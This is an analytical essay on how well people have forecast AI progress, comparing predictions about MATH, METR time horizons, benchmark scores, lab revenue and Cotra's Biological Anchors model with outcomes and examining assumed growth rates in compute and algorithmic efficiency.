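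A trend was already available for MATH. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced the test and reported scores for language models of different sizes. The dataset contains 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. On a sample of them, a computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time Olympiad gold medalist scored 90%. GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, scored 5.4%, and the version with 1.5 billion scored 6.9%.

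A model 15 times as large gained 1.5 points, or about 1.3 points for every tenfold increase. Getting from 6.9% to 40% at that rate takes 26 more tenfold increases, which gives the figure of about 10³⁵ parameters that Hendrycks and colleagues reported. They called this impractical and concluded that progress would require new algorithms. They did take scaling seriously, since the same paper predicted that larger models would soon solve most other text-based tasks.

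The trend also predicted the effect of model size roughly correctly. Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters, 360 times as many as the largest GPT-2, and extrapolating the trend to that size gives a score of about 10%. According to *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), PaLM scored 8.8%. The comparison is rough because the GPT-2 models had extra training on mathematics that PaLM lacked, but it gives no sign that scale alone was about to produce a jump.

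Google then trained a version of PaLM further on mathematical text. This model, Minerva, scored 33.6%. Google raised the score to 50.3% by having Minerva write 64 solutions to each problem and taking the most common final answer. This works because a problem usually has many wrong answers and few ways to write the right one. Of the 41.5 points between PaLM and the record, about 25 came with Minerva's specialized training and about 17 from the voting.

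A forecaster who extrapolated algorithmic progress along with compute would not have predicted this. If effective compute grew 50-fold a year, the higher of the two estimates given earlier, and each tenfold gain in it raised the score as much as a tenfold gain in parameters, a generous assumption, the MATH score would have risen from 6.9% to 9.6% over the 15 months from the paper to Minerva. The Hypermind forecasters had predicted a higher score than that, 12.7%.

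The timing was also luck. Google released Minerva on June 30, 2022, the day the question resolved. Steinhardt gives the previous record as 7%, so the forecasts would have been too high if the question had closed a day earlier. The record score on a single date is therefore a noisy measure of whether people understand a trend.

For the following year, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts. Besides looking at overall trends, he listed possible ways to improve on Minerva, such as better voting or more training data, and guessed how many points each would add. The June 2023 results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, which fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. When their median was 72.5%, Steinhardt pointed out that combining two already published methods should give about 74%.

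He attributes the MMLU gain mainly to scaling up, so the forecasts there were plausibly low because forecasters neglected compute growth. For MATH, his rough breakdown of that year's gain assigns about 11 points to a larger model, trained on more data and with a better balance between the two. He credits another 8 points to training the model on its own worked solutions and subtracts 1 because it had less specialized training data. Growth in the inputs therefore explained over half of the MATH improvement by 2023, though it had recently explained almost none.

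### The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology

The tournament's participants overestimated progress in two other technologies, which suggests they were not generally blind to growth. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Their median forecasts for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air that year were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes respectively, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

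The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. That made them look better on AI and worse on climate technology, which suggests that part of their advantage on AI came from general optimism about technology.

These climate misses don't refute exponential growth bias, which concerns growth that people can see in the data, because here the forecasters expected growth that didn't happen. The misses do show that participants were willing to predict rapid change, even by factors of dozens, when they believed the case for it. On AI spending, they weren't convinced that developers would keep paying.

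Forecasts within AI have also been both too high and too low. The Planned Obsolescence essay reviews a 2016 survey in which machine learning researchers expected faster progress in games and robotics than occurred, and slower progress in language. In Steinhardt's first contest, image classifiers scored 66.6% on a test of whether they can resist deliberately misleading pictures, below the forecast of 70.4%. Computing power was growing throughout, so a forecaster who ignored that growth should have guessed too low on every task, unless some tasks benefit from it much less than others.

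### How much of the error neglect explains

Ignoring growth explains most of the error in the spending forecasts for 2030, while a wrong starting figure explains much of the error for 2024. Ignoring growth probably also explains a good part of the error for MMLU. It explains essentially none of the error for the June 2022 MATH score, because the forecasters had predicted a higher score than the trend implied.

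Forecasts of the distant future can be tested more crudely, by replacing the low growth rates with higher ones and seeing how much the answer changes. Hadshar ran the Direct Approach model with both sets of inputs. The model gives a 76% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with Epoch's growth rates and 53% with the superforecasters'. But when a survey asked the superforecasters directly, their median answer was 3.75%. Correcting the growth rates therefore adds 23 percentage points, while the superforecasters' median answer is 49 points below what the model gives with their own growth rates.

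Some of those 49 points come from a difference in definitions. In the survey, AI counted as transformative only if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year, whereas the model estimates when AI will match people at a transformative task. The superforecasters never endorsed the model, and nobody yet knows whether they were wrong about 2070. But clearly most of their skepticism was about what all that compute would achieve, and better growth figures alone wouldn't have changed their minds.

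The experts expected spending to grow nearly as slowly as the superforecasters did, but gave the four AI outcomes two and a half times the probability. (The two groups of experts differ a little, since the spending figures include experts from outside AI.) So the AI experts' better forecasts on MATH and the Olympiad probably didn't come from knowing the growth rate of training budgets.

A wider range would have helped forecasts of MATH scores in 2021. Researchers had tried only a few models on the test, and hardly anyone had worked on improving the score. Scores on new benchmarks can rise very fast at that stage. On LAMBADA, an earlier test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy had risen from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year. A forecaster who knew of cases like that could have kept 12.7% as the central estimate and still given a score of 50% a real chance.

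## Whether forecasters now use the trends, and how they have done

Participants in the 2022 tournament expected training budgets to nearly level off. Forecasters today have METR's time-horizon chart and public dashboards of growth rates, so they are less likely to make that mistake by accident. Specialist AI forecasters now extrapolate the trends and usually state the rate they assume. Recent forecasts from the wider group of AI experts fit an older, slower version of the trend for the next few months and fall below every published trend for the next few years.

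### What close followers of AI expected of 2025

AI Digest (2025), a website that publishes explainers about AI, surveyed 421 people between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025 about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. It recruited them mainly through its own newsletter and social media. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They were among the people outside AI companies most likely to take the trends seriously.

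Five of the questions were about benchmarks. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's reference solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, Cybench uses problems from cybersecurity competitions, OSWorld tests ordinary computer use, and FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised some of the starting scores.

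| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters expected large gains on every benchmark, and those gains occurred. Epoch AI judged the median forecast to be about right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and fairly close on SWE-bench and OSWorld. After that judgment, it corrected the best known OSWorld score from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubles the forecast's error on that benchmark to nearly 13 points.

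The combined median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was almost exactly right, but this is less impressive than it looks because the median pooled a group that was far too low with one that was a little too high. Before o3, the best score was 2% on a benchmark less than two months old, so there was hardly a trend to extend. o3 then scored 24%, which already beat earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. Those who answered after the o3 announcement overreacted slightly, and their median was around 10% too high.

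On SWE-bench, some respondents reasoned from o3's 71.7% and expected the score to approach its ceiling. But AI Digest says o3 had five attempts at each problem, and the survey counted only first attempts. The best score that counted was 62% in December 2024, so forecasters who added a year of progress to 71.7% started almost 10 points too high.

The opposite happened on Cybench. Many respondents didn't extrapolate at all, and some expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability. The survey also gave them an outdated starting score of 35%. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) acknowledge in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecast implied a gain of 27 points, and adding that gain to 45% would have given 72% and halved the error.

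Respondents could also give 80% intervals, which should contain the outcome about 80% of the time. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the intervals contained the outcome. On revenue only 58% did, which means many respondents were overconfident, in addition to forecasting too low.

These forecasters underestimated some changes connected with AI but overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. They predicted 2%, up from less than 0.5%, but the actual figure was only about 0.6%. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same on the year's forecasts as those who expected it later.

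### The revenue trend that the survey itself contained

Revenue was the clearest case of people extrapolating and still forecasting far too low. Many of those who explained their forecasts started from an outdated figure and assumed growth of only 2x to 3x a year. Only 33 people gave reasons, and most of the reasons were vague. But the question included a short history of each company's revenue, which pointed to a much higher forecast.

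According to the figures that AI Digest supplied, OpenAI's annualized revenue grew from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, a factor of 2.25 in eight months. December 2025 was another 16 months away, or two more periods of the same length. Continuing the trend gives

$3.6 billion × 2.25 × 2.25 = $18.2 billion.

That figure for OpenAI alone is higher than the respondents' median for all three companies. Anthropic's revenue had grown from $100 million in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024, or about 6.3x a year. Another year at that rate would bring it to $6.3 billion. With a little for xAI, the total for the three companies comes to about $25 billion. Actual revenue was 1.2 times that total and 1.9 times the median forecast.

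This calculation benefits from hindsight. Each rate is calculated from two figures, one of them a projection, and a company's growth often slows as it gets bigger. OpenAI had projected revenue of $11.6 billion for all of 2025, which would have made $16 billion for the three companies at year-end look reasonable. Still, 2x to 3x a year was slower than either company's recent growth. Respondents who applied that rate for 12 months also left out the four months that had passed since August.

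### Cotra's scorecard

Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey. She registered her forecasts on December 13, 2024, a week before OpenAI announced o3, and later scored them on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark, with FrontierMath the main exception, and greatly underestimated revenue. She points out that this is the opposite of the usual view that people underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate how useful AI will be in practice.

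She forecast revenue of $17 billion by multiplying the survey's baseline by a growth factor she thought appropriate. The forecast implied growth of 3x to 4x a year, which matched what she had heard about AI revenue from other sources, so she was puzzled by how badly it turned out. A friend who looked into it suggested that the true baseline was $6.4 billion. If so, her growth rate was only somewhat too low, and much of the error came from the survey's outdated baseline.

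Staff at the AI Futures Project made similar errors. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did especially well on Cybench, where progress exceeded the median forecast. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench and the other two did worst on RE-Bench, and in each case they had predicted faster progress than occurred. Expecting rapid growth helped them on some questions and hurt them on others, which is consistent with the survey's benchmark forecasts having no strong bias.

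AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey in January 2026. Cotra, an experienced extrapolator, published her own forecasts for the year at the same time. Three of them were for quantities with established trends, and she treated those trends differently from one another.

She forecast the Epoch Capabilities Index by extending its trend line. The top score was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so she forecast 169 for the end of 2026. The index had reached 166 by September, and Epoch AI's own trend line ends the year at 170, so her forecast looks very good.

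She forecast that the three companies' annualized revenue would grow from $30.5 billion to $110 billion. She described this as roughly a fivefold increase, which was her best guess at growth in the previous year. But $110 billion is only about 3.6 times $30.5 billion, and a fivefold increase would give about $150 billion.

Her third forecast, which she came to regret within two months, was a 24-hour time horizon by December, a little above the long-run trend. The horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes in January, so it had to double about every five months to reach 24 hours. Doubling every four months would have given about 36 hours, and doubling every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year, about 44. Her 80th percentile was around 40 hours, so she had treated the recent rate as a fairly unlikely high outcome, when it could reasonably have been her central forecast.

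The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that changed her mind was very uncertain, but *I underestimated AI capabilities again* also gives a simpler count for the 19 software tasks in METR's collection that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

It may be hard to say exactly how wrong the 24-hour forecast was, because an extrapolated trend can go beyond the range that current tests measure reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

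### The expert panel's forecast for 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey of a broader group. Its 339 experts, carefully chosen from industry, academia and elsewhere, make forecasts about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, asks superforecasters and members of the public many of the same questions.

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach on METR's tasks by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert forecast 3.4 hours.

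To find the growth rate in that forecast, count the doublings. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes

log₂(3.4 ÷ 1.5) = 1.18 doublings.

Making 1.18 doublings in the 8.4 months between April 20 and December 31 means doubling every 7.1 months, almost exactly METR's original estimate from March 2025. By the spring of 2026, METR had published a revised, faster trend, and new models were in line with it. Starting from 1.5 hours, doubling every four months gives 6.4 hours by the end of the year, and doubling every 3.6 months gives 7.6.

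The calculation shows that the median expert's forecast was consistent with the old seven-month growth rate but not with the new one. That doesn't prove the experts looked up the old rate. Someone who vaguely expected the record to double, and then added a bit, would also arrive at 3.4 hours. The public's median was 3 hours, exactly double the starting value.

On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That already beat the public's forecast, and a further gain of 10% over nearly eight months would beat the experts'. The Epoch Capabilities Index kept climbing through September, so the experts' forecast almost certainly understates what models can do, whatever figure METR finally reports.

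Mythos would also have surprised forecasters who extrapolated a faster trend. At one doubling every four months, the record should have reached 3 hours 6 minutes in late August. Part of the explanation may be that the 1.5-hour record was out of date. METR warns that its published results are not a complete account of the most capable models, and that it can take a long time to publish a measurement after starting work on it. Outdated starting figures had also lowered the forecasts of revenue and Cybench scores, so this problem is common in AI forecasting.

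### Was the faster rate visible in the 80% horizon?

Most discussion of METR's trend concerns the 50% horizon, but the panel was asked about the 80% horizon. METR says the two trends are very similar, although they have looked quite different over short periods. An expert who looked only at the 80% figures in late 2025 could have concluded that progress was slow.

In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong user's running notes, listed METR's 80% horizon for GPT-5 as 25 minutes, up from the previous record of 20 minutes shared by o3 and Claude Opus 4. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR measured in December, has an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. From o3 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than tripled, while the 80% horizon rose by about a third.

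By April 20, 2026, the 80% record had jumped to 1.5 hours, 4.5 times o3's figure from a year earlier. Growth at the same rate would bring it to 4.3 hours at the end of December. Measuring from GPT-5 instead gives a doubling time of about 4.6 months and a forecast of 5.3 hours. Both comparisons are rough because METR switched to a larger set of tasks during this period. The 80% figures alone supported a forecast somewhat below the 6 to 8 hours that the faster 50% trend suggests, but each of these methods gives more than 3.4 hours.

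Doubts about METR's measurements do little to justify the slower rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that doubles every horizon raises the whole trend line on a log scale without changing its slope. The analysis couldn't rule out an error that grows with task length, which might arise if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people.

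### The panel's forecasts for later years

The median expert on the panel also gave a 50% chance that a model would manage tasks of eight hours or more at 80% success by 2030. Together with the panel's forecast for the end of 2026, that date shows how quickly the experts expected progress to slow.

| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time in 2026 | Even odds of 8 hours by | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
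|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | 2030 | 3.2 years |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | 2028 | 1.7 years |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | 2037 | 7.8 years |

The last column assumes that the horizon reaches eight hours at the end of the year named. If it did so at the start of that year instead, the doubling time would be about 2.4 years for the experts and 10 months for the superforecasters, still longer than in 2026. If the forecasts are taken at face value, the median expert expected the time horizon to double in seven months and then take more than two years to double again.

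The medians come from separate questions, so they needn't describe any one person's view. Panelists may also have allowed for a serious interruption, such as a collapse in investment, that could delay the date a great deal. But that would move the median this far only if they thought such a delay very likely. A record of 1.5 hours in April 2026 would reach eight hours in September 2027 if it doubled every seven months, as on the old trend, or in February 2027 if it doubled every four months. Experts who thought even the slower trend would probably hold should have given a date in 2027.

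The panel may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, in which case this isn't growth neglect. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives one reason for caution about AI's practical progress. It compares METR-style horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI internally. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. But the panel's question was about METR's comparatively tidy software tasks, so someone who agrees with Naam about messy work inside companies should still expect the benchmark record to rise quickly.

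In 2022, the superforecasters expected less of AI than the experts did. The two groups' forecasts for the end of 2026 are now almost identical, and the superforecasters expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts do. In the summer of 2025 and again in this survey, panelists rated how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average expected level rose most, from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25.

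About 15% of the repeat participants raised their rating by more than one point, and 11% lowered it by more than one point. So although the group's ratings drifted steadily toward a larger impact, participants disagreed a good deal about what the year's news meant.

### Coding problems and data centers

The panel's earlier forecasts about AI research and development, made between November 20 and December 20, 2025, were also too low. The median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

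That conclusion is probably right, but five years of predicted progress in a few weeks is weaker evidence for it than it might seem. According to a note below the institute's article, the hard section then had only 15 problems. The four leading models had solved one each, or 7%, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five. A forecast of 14% therefore amounted to one more solved problem in a year. With so few problems, a single good model can make almost any forecast badly wrong. A sensible forecaster would have given a very wide range, and the panelists did disagree widely, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030.

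The experts were closer to published figures when an official body had already extrapolated the trend. They forecast that the capacity of the world's largest data centers would grow about 17% a year, from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, which is within the International Energy Agency's projected range of 62 to 108. Superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts of 86 and 83 gigawatts. When people can find a respected projection for the exact quantity and date in the question, they seem to stay near it. Forecasters had no such projection for LiveCodeBench Pro, and although they had a chart for time horizons, they had to choose the growth rate and do the arithmetic themselves.

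### Who extrapolates, and at what rate

A fairly small set of specialists now routinely extrapolates the trends. Epoch AI publishes trend lines with intervals, Cotra states the trend before giving her forecast, and the AI Futures Project builds its timelines around METR's data. Their errors have gone in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI comes to automate its own development, included a time-horizon curve that got steeper over time. A commenter on tdo's notes read the curve as putting the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. METR's last measurement of that year, for Claude Opus 4.5, was 27 minutes.

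A few months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledged that coding agents had improved faster over the previous three to five months than the group had expected. The group shortened the doubling time in its forecasting model, partly because METR's revised trend was steeper and partly because new AI models kept following the fast trend that began in 2024. It could correct the mistake quickly because it had written down a rate and could see which number to change.

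The evidence is patchier for respondents to the AI Digest survey. Many of them extrapolated the revenue trend, but many didn't do the same for Cybench. Few explained their forecasts, so we don't know what share of the 421 used a trend on any question. The accuracy of their benchmark forecasts at least shows that they didn't assume AI would stay the same.

The LEAP experts probably know that AI's time horizon has been growing exponentially, since METR's chart is famous and the survey question named the benchmark. Yet their forecast for the end of 2026 fit a rate that was a year out of date, and their date for eight-hour tasks required progress to slow sharply almost at once. Cotra, who knew the data far better, also gave the older rate more weight than it turned out to deserve. Both knew the trend was growing but still had to decide how much of its history to use. Someone who compared only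 the 80% horizons of GPT-5 (25 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5 (27 minutes) would have forecast almost no growth, yet the record was 1.5 hours by the following April.

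## Forecasts that counted growth but set its rate too low

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report is the clearest case of a forecast that included growth in AI's inputs but underestimated it. She projected spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress decades ahead, and chose 2050 as her median date for AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's. By early 2026, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most people's dates for AGI ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Much of the difference comes from the rate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra assumed would be about 30% a year and Epoch AI later estimated at 200%.

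### How the forecast worked

Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and her biology-based guesses spanned 13 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's visual summary of her report lists the median and weight she gave each guess.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
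| Brain-sized neural network, short horizon (up to 17 minutes) | 10³² | 15% |
| Model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon (up to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon (up to 32 years) | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All computation by nervous systems during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The horizon here, which is different from METR's time horizon, is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all these figures were much too low.

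She then projected how much compute a developer could afford. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and spending to double every two years after that until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Chip prices would halve every two and a half years until they had fallen about a millionfold. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. She calculated that the chance a developer could afford the required compute was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

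In her forecast, spending grows about 1.4x a year, compute per dollar about 1.3x and algorithmic efficiency about 1.3x, so effective compute grows 2.4x a year.

### Comparing her rates with the data

In 2025 John Crox compared these assumptions with Epoch AI's data, and Alexander used the comparison to find what had gone wrong. Alexander judges that Cotra was pretty close on spending and chip prices. She left out the growth in the length of training runs. By Epoch's figures, physical compute grew 3.6x a year and algorithmic efficiency grew 3.0x, so effective compute grew 10.7x a year.

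Alexander's essay also gives 3.6x as the growth in effective compute that Cotra expected, but this seems to be a slip, since the essay's own breakdown gives 3.6x as Epoch's figure for physical compute alone. Using the wrong rate makes a large difference once it compounds. Over six years, growth of 10.7x a year multiplies effective compute by almost 700 times as much as growth of 3.6x, and by about 8,000 times as much as growth of 2.4x. The difference between the algorithmic rates alone, 3.0x and 1.3x, compounds to a factor of about 150.

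The 8,000-fold figure overstates Cotra's error so far, because her slow rate for spending growth applied only from 2025. She expected spending to scale up rapidly before then, and it did. Hadshar lists the changes Cotra made in 2022 to her estimate of how much compute a dollar would buy. Undoing them gives roughly 3 to 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for 2025, so the $1 billion training run she forecast for that year would have used 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4, the largest known run, used about 5 × 10²⁶. Her forecast of physical compute for 2025 was therefore about right, and her error up to then was in her forecast of algorithmic progress.

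To see how much each rate matters, take the anchor she weighted most heavily, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, and start from 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025. At her rate, five years of algorithmic progress had already made each operation 1.3⁵ = 3.7 times as useful. The remaining gap is

3 × 10³⁴ ÷ (5 × 10²⁶ × 3.7) = 1.6 × 10⁷,

and growth of 2.4x a year closes it in 19 years. The table repeats the calculation with Epoch's rates, ignoring her ceilings on spending, prices and algorithms.

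| Physical compute, yearly growth from 2025 | Algorithmic progress, yearly growth from 2020 | Requirement met in |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8× (Cotra) | 1.3× (Cotra) | 2044 |
| 3.6× (Epoch) | 1.3× (Cotra) | 2036 |
| 1.8× (Cotra) | 3.0× (Epoch) | 2032 |
| 3.6× (Epoch) | 3.0× (Epoch) | 2030 |

Correcting only Cotra's algorithmic rate brings her date forward by 12 years, and correcting only physical compute brings it forward by 8. Leaving out growth entirely would have made the forecast later by more than either error did. When Hadshar put the 2022 superforecasters' inputs into Cotra's model, the median date moved from 2050 to about 2090, even though the superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. Most of the delay came from their forecasts of nearly flat spending and a slower fall in chip prices.

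Crox's own calculation used a related model that Tom Davidson published in 2023, which adds the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. Using faster growth in compute and algorithms moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also assumed that the AI of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the work of AI research. This cut the compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP and, combined with the faster growth, moved the date to late 2028. Alexander reports that Epoch's numbers moved the model's date for AGI to 2030, which is the average across Crox's scenarios. Better growth rates account for only roughly half of the improvement that Alexander credits to them.

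### Where the 30% came from

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Hernandez and Brown retrained six image-recognition models published between 2012 and 2019, stopping each one when it matched the 2012 model, AlexNet. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute required had halved about every 16 months, so efficiency had improved about 1.7x a year.

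Cotra then slowed this to 1.3x. She reasoned that researchers had been working directly on image recognition, whereas nobody could yet measure progress toward a transformative model, let alone optimize for it. Such a model might also need advances in several areas at once, such as vision, language and motor control. She acknowledged "massive room for judgment" and said some readers would prefer to adjust the other way.

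The adjustment was the smaller part of the error. Over six years, the difference between 1.7x and 1.3x a year compounds to a factor of 5, while the difference between 1.7x and 3.0x compounds to a factor of 30. With the study's unadjusted rate and her growth in physical compute, the calculation above gives 2039 instead of 2044.

Hernandez and Brown had warned that 44x might strongly underestimate progress in image recognition. Their method only works if an old model can reach the target performance. When a capability is new, older methods might have needed an astronomical amount of compute to match it, so researchers leave the comparison out or get a number too large to be useful. Hernandez and Brown thought efficiency might often improve faster before a capability first appears than afterward. Cotra was forecasting a capability that had not yet appeared, so this was a reason to assume a higher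 rate of efficiency improvement.

Faster rates were also available in 2020. David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on Alexander's essay, points out that the same paper reported halving times of between 25 days and 6 months for other, mostly harder tasks. Even a six-month halving time means 4x a year, which would have brought the date in the calculation to 2031. Extending those rates for decades would have been bold, but they show how much the date depended on the choice of task.

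Schneider-Joseph's main criticism, which Alexander highlighted in *Open Thread 422*, concerns Cotra's starting point. She guessed that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of 10. She based this partly on how dialysis machines compare with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. If algorithms improve by 1.3x a year, misplacing the start by a decade makes the efficiency estimate wrong by a factor of 14, and if they improve by 3x a year, by a factor of 59,000.

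### Why the rate is still hard to measure

By December 2022 Epoch AI had a new estimate from historical data, which Hadshar gives as a halving time of 0.75 years, or 2.5x a year. The 3x estimate for language models followed in 2024. Forecasters now have many more studies than Cotra had, but they still disagree on the rate, partly because of how researchers calculate it.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out the usual method. If C is an index of AI capability and T is training compute, researchers assume

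C = A × T

and take A = C ÷ T as the quality of the algorithms. Economists estimate productivity in a similar way, as the output that measured inputs can't explain. In place of a gain that is the same at every scale, the paper offers an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T.

Here good algorithms help only a developer with enough compute to exploit them. Suppose A is already far above T, and compute grows fivefold while algorithms stay the same. C is then T², so it grows 25-fold, and calculating algorithmic progress with the usual formula wrongly gives a fivefold improvement.

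Real algorithms seem to lie between the two formulas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that frontier developers have gained efficiency by a factor of tens of thousands, while developers of small models have gained much less, at a pace closer to that of hardware. The measured rate also depends on which older algorithm researchers use as the baseline. An innovation that yields large gains only at scale can look modest in a small experiment, so its value may go unnoticed until someone spends a lot on it.

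*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 3x estimate, had already tested for this pattern by checking whether newer methods improve faster as models and datasets grow. It found a very small effect, and a version of its statistical model that relied on this effect predicted about as badly as one with no algorithmic progress at all. I put more weight on controlled experiments than on a fit to models that differ in many ways at once, but the frontier figure depends on extrapolating far beyond small experiments.

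The measured gain also depends on how a company makes the comparison. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. With the 2025 algorithms, matching the new model would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company reports a gain of 3.3x. It could instead use the new algorithms to train a model at the 2025 scale. If the old algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is only 2.5x. Davidson guesses that rumored gains of 10x a year come from the first kind of comparison.

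Each number is correct for a different forecast. If compute is expected to triple again, the forecast should use 3.3x, because 3 × 3.3 gives the tenfold rise in effective compute. The 2.5x figure is right for estimating what better algorithms could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. Over six years, using the wrong number produces an error of more than fivefold, even if every measurement is perfect.

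### Did better data rescue the forecast?

Alexander finds the episode encouraging for forecasters, because Cotra chose the right quantities and structure, and fixing one or two inputs turns her forecast into one that would have looked prescient six years later. He has a good case on the structure, since anyone who doubted her 30% could replace it and see what changed. Critics who dismissed the whole exercise gave no number that could be corrected in this way.

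But the corrected forecast hasn't passed a test yet. Alexander's evidence for it is that its date, 2030, matches what well-informed people now expect, and many of them base their expectations on the same trends. The correction also relied on data from 2020 to 2025. In 2020, Cotra had no chart of algorithmic progress in language models, and the only other systematic study of algorithmic progress she knew of was from 2013 and mostly covered tasks outside machine learning.

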